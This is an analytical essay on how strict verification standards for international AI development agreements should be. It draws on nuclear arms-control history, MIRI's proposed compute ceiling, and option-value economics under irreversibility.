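# Too strict or too lax: irreversibility and the choice of a verification standard for AI agreements

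## What a verification standard is, and the case for starting strict

States that want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence could agree to limit its development, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Proposals include a ceiling on the size of new AI systems, compulsory tests before release and a halt to certain lines of research. A state that accepts such a limit gives up possible gains, and it will want to know that the other parties are doing the same. Inspectors, satellites and informants can provide some evidence of this but not certainty, so the parties have to decide how much doubt they will tolerate. The level of assurance they settle on is the agreement's verification standard.

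One argument for starting with a strict standard is that the parties can loosen it later if it proves stricter than necessary. If they start with a lax standard and it proves too lax, one party may already have cheated in secret and gained a lead that the others can never close. This argument depends on several claims about AI, treaties and what people will learn in the meantime, and most of those claims are disputed.

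### Evidence, judgement and response

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a guide for members of the US Congress, defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an arms control agreement. The treaty text sets out what counts as compliance. Monitoring collects evidence through satellites that photograph missile bases, radars that follow test flights and inspectors who visit plants. Analysts compare the results, but some ambiguity nearly always remains. Political leaders then have to decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation, a step Woolf calls essentially political. If they decide it does, they can ask for an explanation, build up their own forces to offset the other side's gain or, in the extreme case, leave the treaty.

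Monitoring is collecting evidence, verification is judging whether a party complied, and enforcement is how the other parties respond to a violation. For example, taking a satellite picture of a windowless building with its own power station is monitoring, concluding that the building holds an undeclared data centre is verification, and banning exports in response is enforcement.

Writers on AI use the word in much the same way. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, counts as verification any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. It distinguishes a Prover, who tries to show that it is complying, from a Verifier, who examines the proof. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a verification mechanism is meant to give one party greater confidence that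 another is following the rules. Confidence comes in degrees, so a standard is needed to set how much is enough.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate verification from the enforcement that follows it. The Prover declares what computing equipment it owns and how it uses it, and the Verifier checks that the declarations are true and complete. Nuclear non-proliferation has the same division. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow created no such agency. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), each government analysed the data, reached its own conclusions about compliance and took its complaints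 to a joint commission.

Even the strictest verification standard cannot ensure that a state will act on a violation it is sure of. Woolf recalls that many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s opposed arms treaties because they expected the United States to detect Soviet cheating and then fail to respond, for lack of weapons or political will.

### The four quantities in a standard

To say how sure they need to be, the parties must decide how large a violation they want to detect, with what probability, how soon after it begins, and with what rate of false alarms, meaning findings of violation against a party that complied.

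Suppose two states sign an agreement to declare every training run above 10^24 FLOP before it starts. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations ("floating-point operations") it takes. An undeclared run above 10^24 FLOP is a violation. The invented figures below show what a lax and a strict standard for this promise might look like.

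| What the parties settle | Lax standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest undeclared run they must detect | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Probability of detecting it | 50% | 95% |
| Time from start of run to detection | one year | one week |
| False alarms | one in ten years | one in ten years |

A calculation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, shows why the timing of a warning matters. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That is 11,680 chip-days, so a thousand H100s working at the same efficiency would finish in about twelve days. A warning after one week would leave time to stop them, but if the warning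 came after a year, the model would have existed for eleven months and its owner could already have copied it.

The limit on false alarms is the same in both columns of the table, and meeting it accounts for much of the expense of a strict standard. With the same evidence, a Verifier can catch more cheats only by accusing more readily, so it will also accuse more innocent parties. If it makes 200 checks a year and errs in one per cent of them, it wrongly accuses a compliant partner about twice a year. To stay within one false alarm in ten years, it can err only once in 2,000 checks. Raising the probability of detection from 50 to 95 per cent without more false alarms therefore takes better evidence, which means more inspectors, more devices on the chips and more access to sensitive sites. Baker and colleagues point out that verification methods also have trouble telling a small violation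 from statistical noise, because they often rely on random sampling and approximation.

The probability of detection is also limited by the weakest part of the system. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheat will choose the route on which discovery is least likely. If inspectors would catch a false declaration at a known data centre 95 times in 100, but would find a secret data centre only 30 times in 100, the cheat will build the secret one and the chance of detection is 30 in 100. The IAEA's older safeguards had a weakness of this kind. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that they concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system greatly. Baker finds no known major failure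 in the strongest nuclear systems, though an undiscovered violation would not appear in such a record.

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and they leave it to political leaders to weigh the degree of certainty against time, cost and security risks. For AI hardware, they expect this choice to be fine-grained, since states can adjust the intensity of many separate tools. The security risk arises because measures that let a state prove its compliance may also show a rival how its data centres, models or military systems work.

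A strict standard demands more assurance than a lax one. A standard is too strict if it demands more assurance than the parties would choose if they knew how decisive cheating would be, and too lax if it demands less.

### How much was enough in nuclear arms control

American officials faced the same choice in the 1970s, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, and chose "adequate" verification. In Woolf's account, a treaty met this standard if the United States had high confidence that it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. *SALT II*, an American paper on the second SALT treaty, explains that verification exists to protect the substance of the agreement, "not to win technical, legal points". The United States had to be able to detect a covert attempt to develop and suddenly deploy weapons in strategically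 significant numbers, along with lesser signs that Moscow meant to abandon the treaty, but not every small departure from the text.

Military significance determined the size of violation that mattered, and the time needed for a response determined how soon a violation had to be detected. The
 standard used the phrase "high confidence" in place of a probability, and nobody wrote down a tolerable rate of false alarms. In practice, the two governments took doubtful cases to their joint commission, where an explanation or a change of procedure resolved most of them.

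The Reagan administration thought this standard too lenient. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that a country that ignored such violations would be harmed politically. They asked for "effective" verification, which also covered violations that called only for a political response. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* went further and argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile as an example.

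The two standards lead to different conclusions about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one stood well inside the border, so it plainly violated the treaty. Podvig and Woolf consider its military significance questionable because it was unsuitable for directing a missile defence, and they think it required no military countermeasure from the United States. The United States pressed the case anyway, since the violation raised fair questions about Soviet compliance elsewhere, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

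The difference shrank when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, testified on the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. He claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without a real prospect that the United States would get some indication of it. Woolf notes that this is close to the older formula. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, at the other extreme, limited deployed warheads but had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. Washington planned the same reductions with or without Russian ones, so a Russian violation would have given it no reason to change its own forces.

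The United States thus demanded more assurance when an undetected violation could do more damage. For missiles, officials could estimate that damage because they knew roughly what another hundred warheads would change. Podvig and Woolf suggest that the nuclear balance was perhaps robust enough to absorb some cheating. In the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked, "What scale of evasion would be militarily significant?" Nobody has an answer to that question for AI, and the case for starting strict begins from that ignorance.

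### The asymmetry argument

The argument concerns covert breakout, a secret violation that goes far enough to yield the capability the agreement exists to prevent. It has five premises.

1. *Nobody knows whether a covert gain would be decisive.* A secret training run might produce a somewhat better model. It might also give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead so large and durable that the other parties can no longer restore the balance.
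2. *If the gain is decisive, the failure of a lax standard is permanent.* The parties cannot go back and inspect more carefully.
3. *The costs of a strict standard end when the parties loosen it.* Inspections, delays and lost business are a burden for as long as they last, and then they stop.
4. *Useful evidence will arrive.* In a few years the parties will know more about how much a secret run of a given size could achieve.
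5. *The strict standard is available to choose.* The other side would sign it, and the means of carrying it out exist.

Given all five, the parties compare two possible mistakes. They could start strict and go through some years of unnecessary inspection because cheating turns out to be harmless, or start lax and lose for good because cheating turns out to be decisive. Starting strict keeps both courses open until they know more, an advantage economists call option value.

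The case for starting strict requires decisive cheating to be a serious enough possibility to justify the burden of strict verification, even if it is unlikely. The case fails if any of its premises is false. For instance, if no further evidence were coming, the parties would never learn that they could relax the standard, and the temporary burden would become permanent. If the other side would refuse to sign a strict agreement, the alternative to a lax standard would be no agreement at all.

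### MIRI's case for a low ceiling

The fullest published reasoning of this kind is about how strict a rule should be, rather than how strictly to verify it. A rule fixes what the parties may not do, while verification concerns how sure each must be that the others are obeying. One can be strict without the other. For example, states could ban all large training runs and send no inspectors, or permit enormous runs and post an inspector in every data centre. Baker and colleagues also keep the two apart. A Verifier may establish beyond doubt that a model was trained with fewer operations than the limit, but whether the limit prevents any harm is a separate question.

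Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present MIRI's draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models near the frontier in 2025, which took roughly four and five times as much computation, respectively. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The draft recommends "a conservative approach" on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities and that a ceiling set too high would do massive harm.

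In its separate post on thresholds, MIRI concedes that a ceiling that is too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". It then explains why researchers cannot predict where the ceiling should be. Scaling laws relate the computation used to train a model to its error in predicting text, but researchers cannot tell from the error rate what the model can do in the world. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a model trained at the ceiling two years after the draft would match one trained with nine times as much computation at the time of the draft. MIRI calls its own ceiling of 10^24 FLOP a gamble, because it works only if that much computation is not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist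 when the agreement begins.

It adds that current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities, including automated AI research. From this it concludes that the world should be cautious, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the correct decision is to brake hard. The comparison assumes two of the five premises, since going over a cliff is final and a driver who has braked can drive on when the fog lifts. MIRI does say that the parties can revise the thresholds later under the draft's amendment rules. It also gives a reason to expect less uncertainty later. If a halt really did stop progress in algorithms and data, scaling laws might begin to yield solid predictions.

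The draft also argues against delaying a pause. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures. In the meantime, chips spread and states may build secret facilities. The threefold yearly trend also makes inspection harder, because the cluster of chips that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. After three years, a task that once needed 1,000 chips would need 37. This argument concerns verification itself, and it strengthens the case for starting early because inspectors may not be able to provide the same assurance later.

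Baker and colleagues give a milder version of the same advice. They write that conservative thresholds may be necessary where a rule cannot precisely target the harmful activity, and that governments should reassess these thresholds periodically.

### What carries over from the rule to its verification

MIRI's uncertainty about what scale of training is dangerous also applies to the verification standard. If nobody knows that scale, the parties can't know how small an undeclared run inspectors must be able to find, so they can't calculate the top row of the table.

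If a ceiling is too high, a company can cause the disaster while obeying the law, but if verification is too lax, somebody must still decide to cheat, escape detection, and gain something decisive. Each step has a probability below one, and the danger is the product of these probabilities. Baker gives reasons to think a lax standard raises the first two. Under weak verification, states have less to fear from cheating, more reason to cheat before the others do, and a better chance of completing the violation. He says this requires that states recognise the system is weak, and that they either face incentives like those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, or at least trust each other very little.

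The two kinds of strictness can also conflict, because a lower compute ceiling is harder to verify. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on a hundred thousand chips is much easier to detect than a run of 10^24 FLOP on a thousand. Ease of monitoring therefore favors a higher ceiling, but MIRI chose to give it little weight. Its draft forbids clusters of more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and MIRI admits that clusters of that size probably cannot be reliably monitored. The stricter rule therefore gives less assurance of compliance. A government that applied the asymmetry argument only to verification might well prefer a higher ceiling that it could actually check.

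MIRI also stops short of the most cautious option. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would instead keep the chips under monitoring so that people can go on using existing models, a choice they describe as a balance of costs and benefits. The asymmetry is a reason to lean toward strictness, but it does not determine how strict the standard should be.

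### Where critics attack

Few objections touch the premise that nobody knows how much a covert gain would matter. The others all have critics.

Some doubt that a lax standard's failure would be permanent (premise 2), because a secret lead might not last. The nuclear tradition of adequate verification rested on the assumption that a state could offset a violation once it had detected one. In its own draft, MIRI guesses that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, though rivals that had halted under an agreement would start from further behind.

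A state cannot take back secrets that inspectors have already seen, which is a problem for the premise that the drawbacks of strictness end when the standard is loosened (premise 3). A strict standard might also stay in force after the parties have learned that it is too strict. Some of the evidence that is supposed to arrive (premise 4) may come with time, but some may come only from building and using more capable systems, which a strict regime would restrict.

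The most practical objections concern availability (premise 5). Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and they proposed a staged path towards it that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. Baker recommends the same order for AI, starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments can close quickly once they have the political will. Krass wrote in his book for SIPRI that, after forty years of talks between the superpowers, it had never been clear how far their worries about verification reflected a desire for lasting agreements and how far they were a convenient way to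 prevent agreement where neither side really wanted limits.

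## Why irreversible choices under uncertainty call for caution, and when they do not

The idea behind starting with a strict standard comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a government should treat wild land when it does not yet know how much people will value keeping it wild. Claude Henry published on the same problem that year. A government that leaves the land alone can still build on it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. It therefore has a stronger reason to wait if it expects to learn more before its next decision than if it expects to learn nothing. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. The effect applies only partly to verification, because parties can usually reverse a lax standard more easily than a government can reverse the development of wild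 land.

### A dam now or a dam later

*Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* (Treich, 2000) gives the example of a dam that costs 500 to build and brings in 200 immediately. In the next period it will bring in either 1,000 or nothing, with equal odds. If we ignore interest, building now is worth 200 on average (-500 + 200 + 500), so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it.

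Waiting is worth more. A government that waits gives up the first 200 but learns which future has arrived before it spends anything. Half the time it builds and gains 500, and half the time it keeps its money, so its expected gain is 250.

Treich points out that this advantage depends on both irreversibility and new information. If the government could get its 500 back, it would build at once and undo the project if the bad future came. If it learned nothing while waiting, it would face the same gamble one period later without the first 200, and that gamble is worth zero on average.

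The quasi-option value is the extra value that the prospect of information gives to waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines it as the advantage of waiting over building when the government expects to learn more, minus that advantage when it does not. Here, waiting is worth 50 more than building with learning (250 against 200) and 200 less without it (zero against 200), so the quasi-option value is 250. It can never be negative in this setting, because a government that has already built cannot use the information and one that has waited can ignore it.

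Building now can still be the right choice when quasi-option value is positive. If the dam brought in 300 at once instead of 200, building now would be worth 300 and waiting still only 250. The quasi-option value would be the same as before, but the government should build. Fisher and Hanemann stress that this is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's claim that irreversibility lowers the net benefit of an act, since the act may still be worthwhile. They also agree with an earlier critic that quasi-option value is a result of a proper analysis, not an input to it. Negotiators whose estimates already allow for future learning should therefore not add a further premium for flexibility.

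Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later popularized the theory of "real options" in business economics. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms cannot recover most of what they invest but can often delay investing until they know more. Such an opportunity resembles a call option, a right to buy a share later at a set price, which the holder uses up by exercising it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this option value was the same as the quasi-option value used in environmental economics. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), other economists then found that the two coincide only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point in 2005. In the dam example, Dixit and Pindyck's value is 50, the gain from being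 able to postpone. The quasi-option value is 250, because it measures what the information is worth to a government that has already decided to wait. Both calculations lead the government to wait. Quasi-option value is more useful for verification because it isolates how much the prospect of learning adds to the case for one standard over another.

### A two-period model of the standard

The same reasoning applies to a verification standard in a hypothetical agreement that lasts two periods. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

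- The chance that cheating is decisive is p = 0.1.
- Under a lax standard, the chance of a covert breakout is q = 0.2 in each period. Under a strict standard it is zero.
- A strict standard costs c = 1 per period, and a lax one costs nothing.
- A breakout costs H if cheating is decisive and nothing if it is not. An H of 50 means a loss as bad as fifty periods of strict verification.

After the first period, the parties learn whether cheating is decisive and reset the standard.

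If they start strict, they lose 1 in the first period. With probability 0.1, they learn that cheating is decisive and lose 1 again. Otherwise, they relax the standard. The expected loss is c + pc = 1.1.

If the parties start with a lax standard, they lose nothing at first. With probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, cheating is decisive and somebody breaks out, which causes a loss of H. With probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, cheating is decisive but nobody has broken out yet, so they tighten the standard and lose 1. The expected loss is pqH + p(1 - q)c = 0.02H + 0.08.

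Starting strict has the lower expected loss if H is greater than 51. In general the threshold is c/(pq) + c, so it depends mostly on how likely a decisive breakout is in the first period. If p were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, H would have to exceed 5,001.

When H is 52, expecting to learn changes the parties' best first choice from lax to strict. If they expect to learn nothing, their best choice is to stay lax in both periods. The chance of at least one breakout would then be 1 - 0.8² = 0.36, and the expected cost would be 0.1 × 0.36 × 52 = 1.872. Staying strict in both periods would cost 2, and switching halfway in either direction would cost slightly more than 2.

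| Expected cost at H = 52 | Start strict | Start lax |
|---|---|---|
| The parties expect to learn nothing | 2 | 1.872 |
| The parties expect to learn after period 1 | 1.1 | 1.12 |
| Saving from learning | 0.9 | 0.752 |

The quasi-option value of the strict start is 0.9 - 0.752 = 0.148. It is just enough to turn a disadvantage of 0.128 into an advantage of 0.02.

The quasi-option value of the strict start is so small because learning helps the lax start too. A government that has built a dam can do nothing with later information, but parties that have started lax can still tighten the standard unless a decisive breakout has already happened, and in this example the chance of that is only 2 per cent. If they could never tighten a lax standard, the loss from starting lax would be 1.872 even with learning, the quasi-option value of the strict start would rise to 0.9, and the strict start would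 be better whenever H exceeded about 31. Describing the lax standard itself as irreversible, when only the breakout is, therefore overstates the case for strictness.

In this model, option value also seldom changes the best first choice. With these numbers, the prospect of learning does so only when H lies between 51 and about 56. Below that range the parties should start lax, and above it they should start strict, whether or not they expect to learn. Once H passes about 61, the quasi-option value falls to zero, because parties that started lax would tighten in the second period even if they learned nothing, and information would reduce the expected loss equally after either start. At H = 1,000, the expected loss is 1.1 from starting strict and 20.08 from starting lax, and the whole difference comes from the breakout risk in the first period.

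So a government that thinks a decisive breakout would be catastrophic can justify strict verification without the irreversibility effect, but it needs good reasons for its estimates of p, q and H. Learning still matters to such a government because it lowers the expected burden of strictness from 2 to 1.1, provided that the other side is willing to sign the strict version and the parties relax the standard when they learn that they can.

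### When better information calls for less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for choices that are all or nothing, or for benefits that rise linearly with the amount of development. The choice in the two-period model is also all or nothing. Actual verification standards come in degrees, and economists have found that the effect can fail for choices of that kind.

In 1980 Larry Epstein gave a general condition for whether expecting better information should make a government more cautious today. Suppose the government is choosing how much of something risky, such as pollution, to allow. Allowing one more unit today changes how well things can go tomorrow, by an amount that depends on what the government will then believe about the danger. Better information spreads those future beliefs out, some more alarming and some more reassuring, without changing their average. If the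 graph of the extra unit's value tomorrow against the government's belief is concave, meaning that it bends downward, this spread lowers the unit's average value, so a government that expects better information should allow less today. If the graph is convex, bending upward, the government should allow more.

The condition is general, but it is of little use without knowing the shape of the curve. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out the shape for a product that may prove toxic. People consume it in two periods, part of the first dose stays in the body or the environment, and researchers refine their estimate of the harm between the two periods. Gollier and colleagues asked whether people who expect this research should consume less in the first period than people who expect none.

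Whether the prospect of better information leads people to be cautious earlier depends on two properties of their utility function v, which gives the satisfaction they draw from each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = -v″/v′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = -v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. The prospect of better information leads to earlier caution only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, P ≥ 2A.

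Two opposite effects produce this condition. People who will know more tomorrow can expect to make better choices then. This makes them better off on average and less worried about the future, so they consume more today. But they will also react more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future exposure less predictable, and prudent people consume less today to prepare for that. The prospect of learning more therefore leads to caution only if the second effect is stronger.

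For a common family of utility functions, risk aversion and prudence both depend on a single number γ, called relative risk aversion. At consumption x, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds when γ is no greater than 1. Gollier and colleagues report that econometric estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In their simulation with γ at 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative research cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when they added an irreversibility constraint, under which nobody could remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With γ at 2, better information raised consumption when there was no constraint, but under the constraint it raised consumption at some levels of information and lowered it at others.

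The result is about how the prospect of information changes people's caution. People with a high γ may be very careful to begin with, and expecting research makes them somewhat less so.

In climate policy, irreversibility does not always call for caution. Gollier and colleagues cite 1997 work by Alistair and David Ulph, who found that the irreversibility effect does not hold even in a textbook model of global warming, and that irreversibility may sometimes call for higher emissions today. Emissions are irreversible in such models because they cannot be negative. Gollier and colleagues think it unlikely that a government would ever want negative emissions. The more realistic problem is that high emissions today would force deep cuts later, which is costly but possible.

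Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the effect by arguing that Gollier and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may still hold where the condition fails. They regard the true exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. One exception, reported in the abstract of a related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, occurs when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Twelve years after the original result, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, still judged that the general advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because other effects interfere with the irreversibility effect.

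For verification, the dispute matters most where the danger builds up gradually. Under a lax standard, a state might collect undeclared chips year after year without breaking out. Tightening the standard later would stop further additions, but it might not uncover the chips already hidden. As with the toxic product, the first choice then both limits what the parties can do in the second period and makes that period more dangerous. The prospect of better information could therefore favour either more or less caution at the start. Parties that expect to recognise the danger in time and clamp down may reasonably inspect less today. A sudden and final breakout is more like the dam, so the original result is more likely to hold in that case.

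A cautious choice can also be irreversible. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be as impossible to recover as lost benefits, for example when the money goes into equipment with only one use. Gollier and colleagues cite a climate model by Charles Kolstad in which society cannot quickly undo its investment in pollution control. In that model, the prospect of learning more is a reason against early precaution. Purpose-built inspection devices and monitored data centres would be investments of this kind.

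### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

So far the information has arrived on its own between the two periods. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. An oil company has to do some development, by drilling exploratory wells, to find out whether a field holds commercial quantities of oil, whereas a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest stands. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but add that a small amount may be enough.

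The same division runs through recent economic models of AI regulation, under the names learning by waiting and learning by doing.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and sectors that have already adopted it may then be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate that does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. For instance, if that probability starts at 10 per cent and the arrival rate is 0.2 a year, five years without a disaster lower it to about 4 per cent.

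In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster has become improbable. The planner is risk-neutral, so this caution comes entirely from the possibility of being unable to reverse adoption. They also find that, beyond some date, adoption should be slower if the technology improves faster. The harm from misuse grows with the technology's power, and when future gains are growing quickly, a short delay gives up little of their total value.

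For a verification standard, this reasoning supports starting with a strict standard and relaxing it gradually. It assumes that years without a disaster are evidence of safety even when hardly anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt this assumption mainly for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. The assumption is harder to accept for a treaty that halts large training runs, because five years without a disaster would be weak evidence that such runs are safe if nobody had carried one out. The parties would have to learn from research on existing models, or from the more predictable scaling laws that MIRI hopes a halt would bring.

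Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so a planner cannot learn without adopting. If adoption is reversible, this favours faster adoption. Suppose that AI yields a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 5 per period if it is harmful, and the planner values next period at 90 per cent of this one. A planner who learned nothing from adoption would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 20 per cent. A planner who learns from adoption would accept a chance of up to about 32 per cent, because full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can withdraw it if so.

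If adoption is irreversible, the answer also depends on what the planner would do on present evidence. Gans calls the planner an optimist if they would adopt and a pessimist if they would not. The table gives his results on how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
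| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A pessimist might speed up adoption because a limited trial may show that the technology is safe enough to use widely. If the chance of harm is high enough, even a limited trial is not worthwhile.

The two-period model illustrates how much the source of information matters. Suppose the parties learn whether cheating is decisive only if they start lax. If they start strict, they learn nothing and stay strict, so the cost of a strict start is 2 instead of 1.1. Starting strict is then better only if H exceeds 96, compared with 51 before. If a strict start gives them an even chance of learning whether cheating is decisive, its cost is 1.55 and the threshold is 73.5.

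Those figures overstate the case against strict verification, because most of the evidence comes from building and testing powerful models, which parties can permit under strict inspection. For example, they could allow a few large training runs in jointly monitored data centres, study what the resulting models can do, and still look hard for secret runs elsewhere. Gans's argument would then support a higher ceiling on training, at least for supervised runs, but not a laxer verification standard. Lax verification does produce some evidence about how often states cheat and what they gain, but it does so through the breakouts that the parties are trying to prevent.

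Supervised tests also have limits. Gans notes that laboratory evidence is least reliable where the effects of AI depend on how people respond to it. Whether a secret model would give its owner a decisive advantage depends partly on how quickly rival governments would notice and how they would respond. A test in a monitored data centre could show that a model finds weaknesses in military networks, but not how well another state would defend itself.

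### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale it back down. The firm learns as the scale grows and as time passes, and it may learn more than the regulator does. It is also more willing than society to take risks, for instance because it captures much of the gain if the technology is good but bears only part of the harm if it is bad. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

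That policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps the scale of the technology at the level it would choose itself on the evidence it has, and leaves the firm free below the cap. The firm has a greater appetite for risk than society does, so society has no reason to object if the firm goes slower than the cap. The cap matters when the firm is optimistic enough to continue but the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) has a simpler version of this result, in which the firm learned only by doing and the best policy included a hard quota. The newer paper also shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only such policy that the regulator would still want to follow later on, so it needs no binding promise in advance.

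An adjustable ceiling on training comes closer to a workable treaty than either a permanent ceiling or free adoption. The parties would review the ceiling at fixed intervals and raise it as evidence came in from supervised runs and research. They could review their verification standard on the same timetable. If they learned that undeclared runs below a certain size were harmless, they could stop looking for them.

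However, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled the technology and can make it prohibitively expensive to exceed the ceiling. A treaty has to achieve both through verification and enforcement. If inspectors would detect only half of all secret runs above the ceiling, it is no longer a hard limit, and the theorem does not show how much the parties should spend on making it one. The guarantee of an adaptive speed limit depends on nobody secretly exceeding the current ceiling, which is a reason to want strong verification of that ceiling.

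### One regulator and several rivals

All these models have a single authority that weighs gains and losses for society as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner counts every harm, and they discuss taxes that could correct the choices of firms that ignore some harms. No authority can tax the United States and China to make them account for each other's losses. If one side gains a decisive advantage, it benefits and the other suffers a loss of H.

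The two-period model assumes that a breakout under a lax standard is equally likely whether or not cheating is decisive. But a rival that suspects cheating would be decisive will probably try harder to cheat. If the chance of a breakout were 0.4 per period when cheating is decisive, instead of 0.2, starting strict would be the better choice at any H above 26. Rivalry can thus make the case for a strict start stronger than a single planner's calculation would suggest.

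Learning is also less dependable in practice than in the two-period model, where all the parties find out at the same moment whether cheating is decisive. One state's laboratories may find out first. If they discover that an undeclared run of modest size would give a decisive lead, their government has a reason to keep the discovery secret and perhaps to act on it. The other parties might take its silence as a sign that cheating is not decisive, and relax the standard when they most need it. Evidence from jointly supervised tests would be safer to rely on, because every party would see the results.

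Finally, a single regulator can change its policy as soon as its beliefs change, but states have to agree on what the evidence means and then consent to a new standard. Any of them may prefer the old standard for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

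## Whether a covert breakout would be beyond recovery

A covert breakout is beyond recovery only if three conditions hold. The cheating party reaches a decisive capability before the others discover the violation and respond. Its lead lasts. And the others cannot undo that lead by catching up, by sabotage or by coercion. If any condition fails, the breakout may still do harm, but less than H, the loss from a decisive breakout in the two-period model.

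### Detection, response and breakout time

The other parties can stop a breakout only if they have time both to find it and to act:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of the violation to its discovery, and response time runs from discovery until countermeasures take effect. Breakout time runs from the start of the violation until the violator has a decisive capability.

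Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a covert breakout in each month that it runs. They would miss a six-month breakout with probability 0.8⁶ = 0.26, and so discover it 74 per cent of the time. If the response takes two months, however, they can stop the breakout only by discovering it in the first four months, and the chance of that is 59 per cent. They would discover a two-month breakout 36 per cent of the time, but always too late to stop it.

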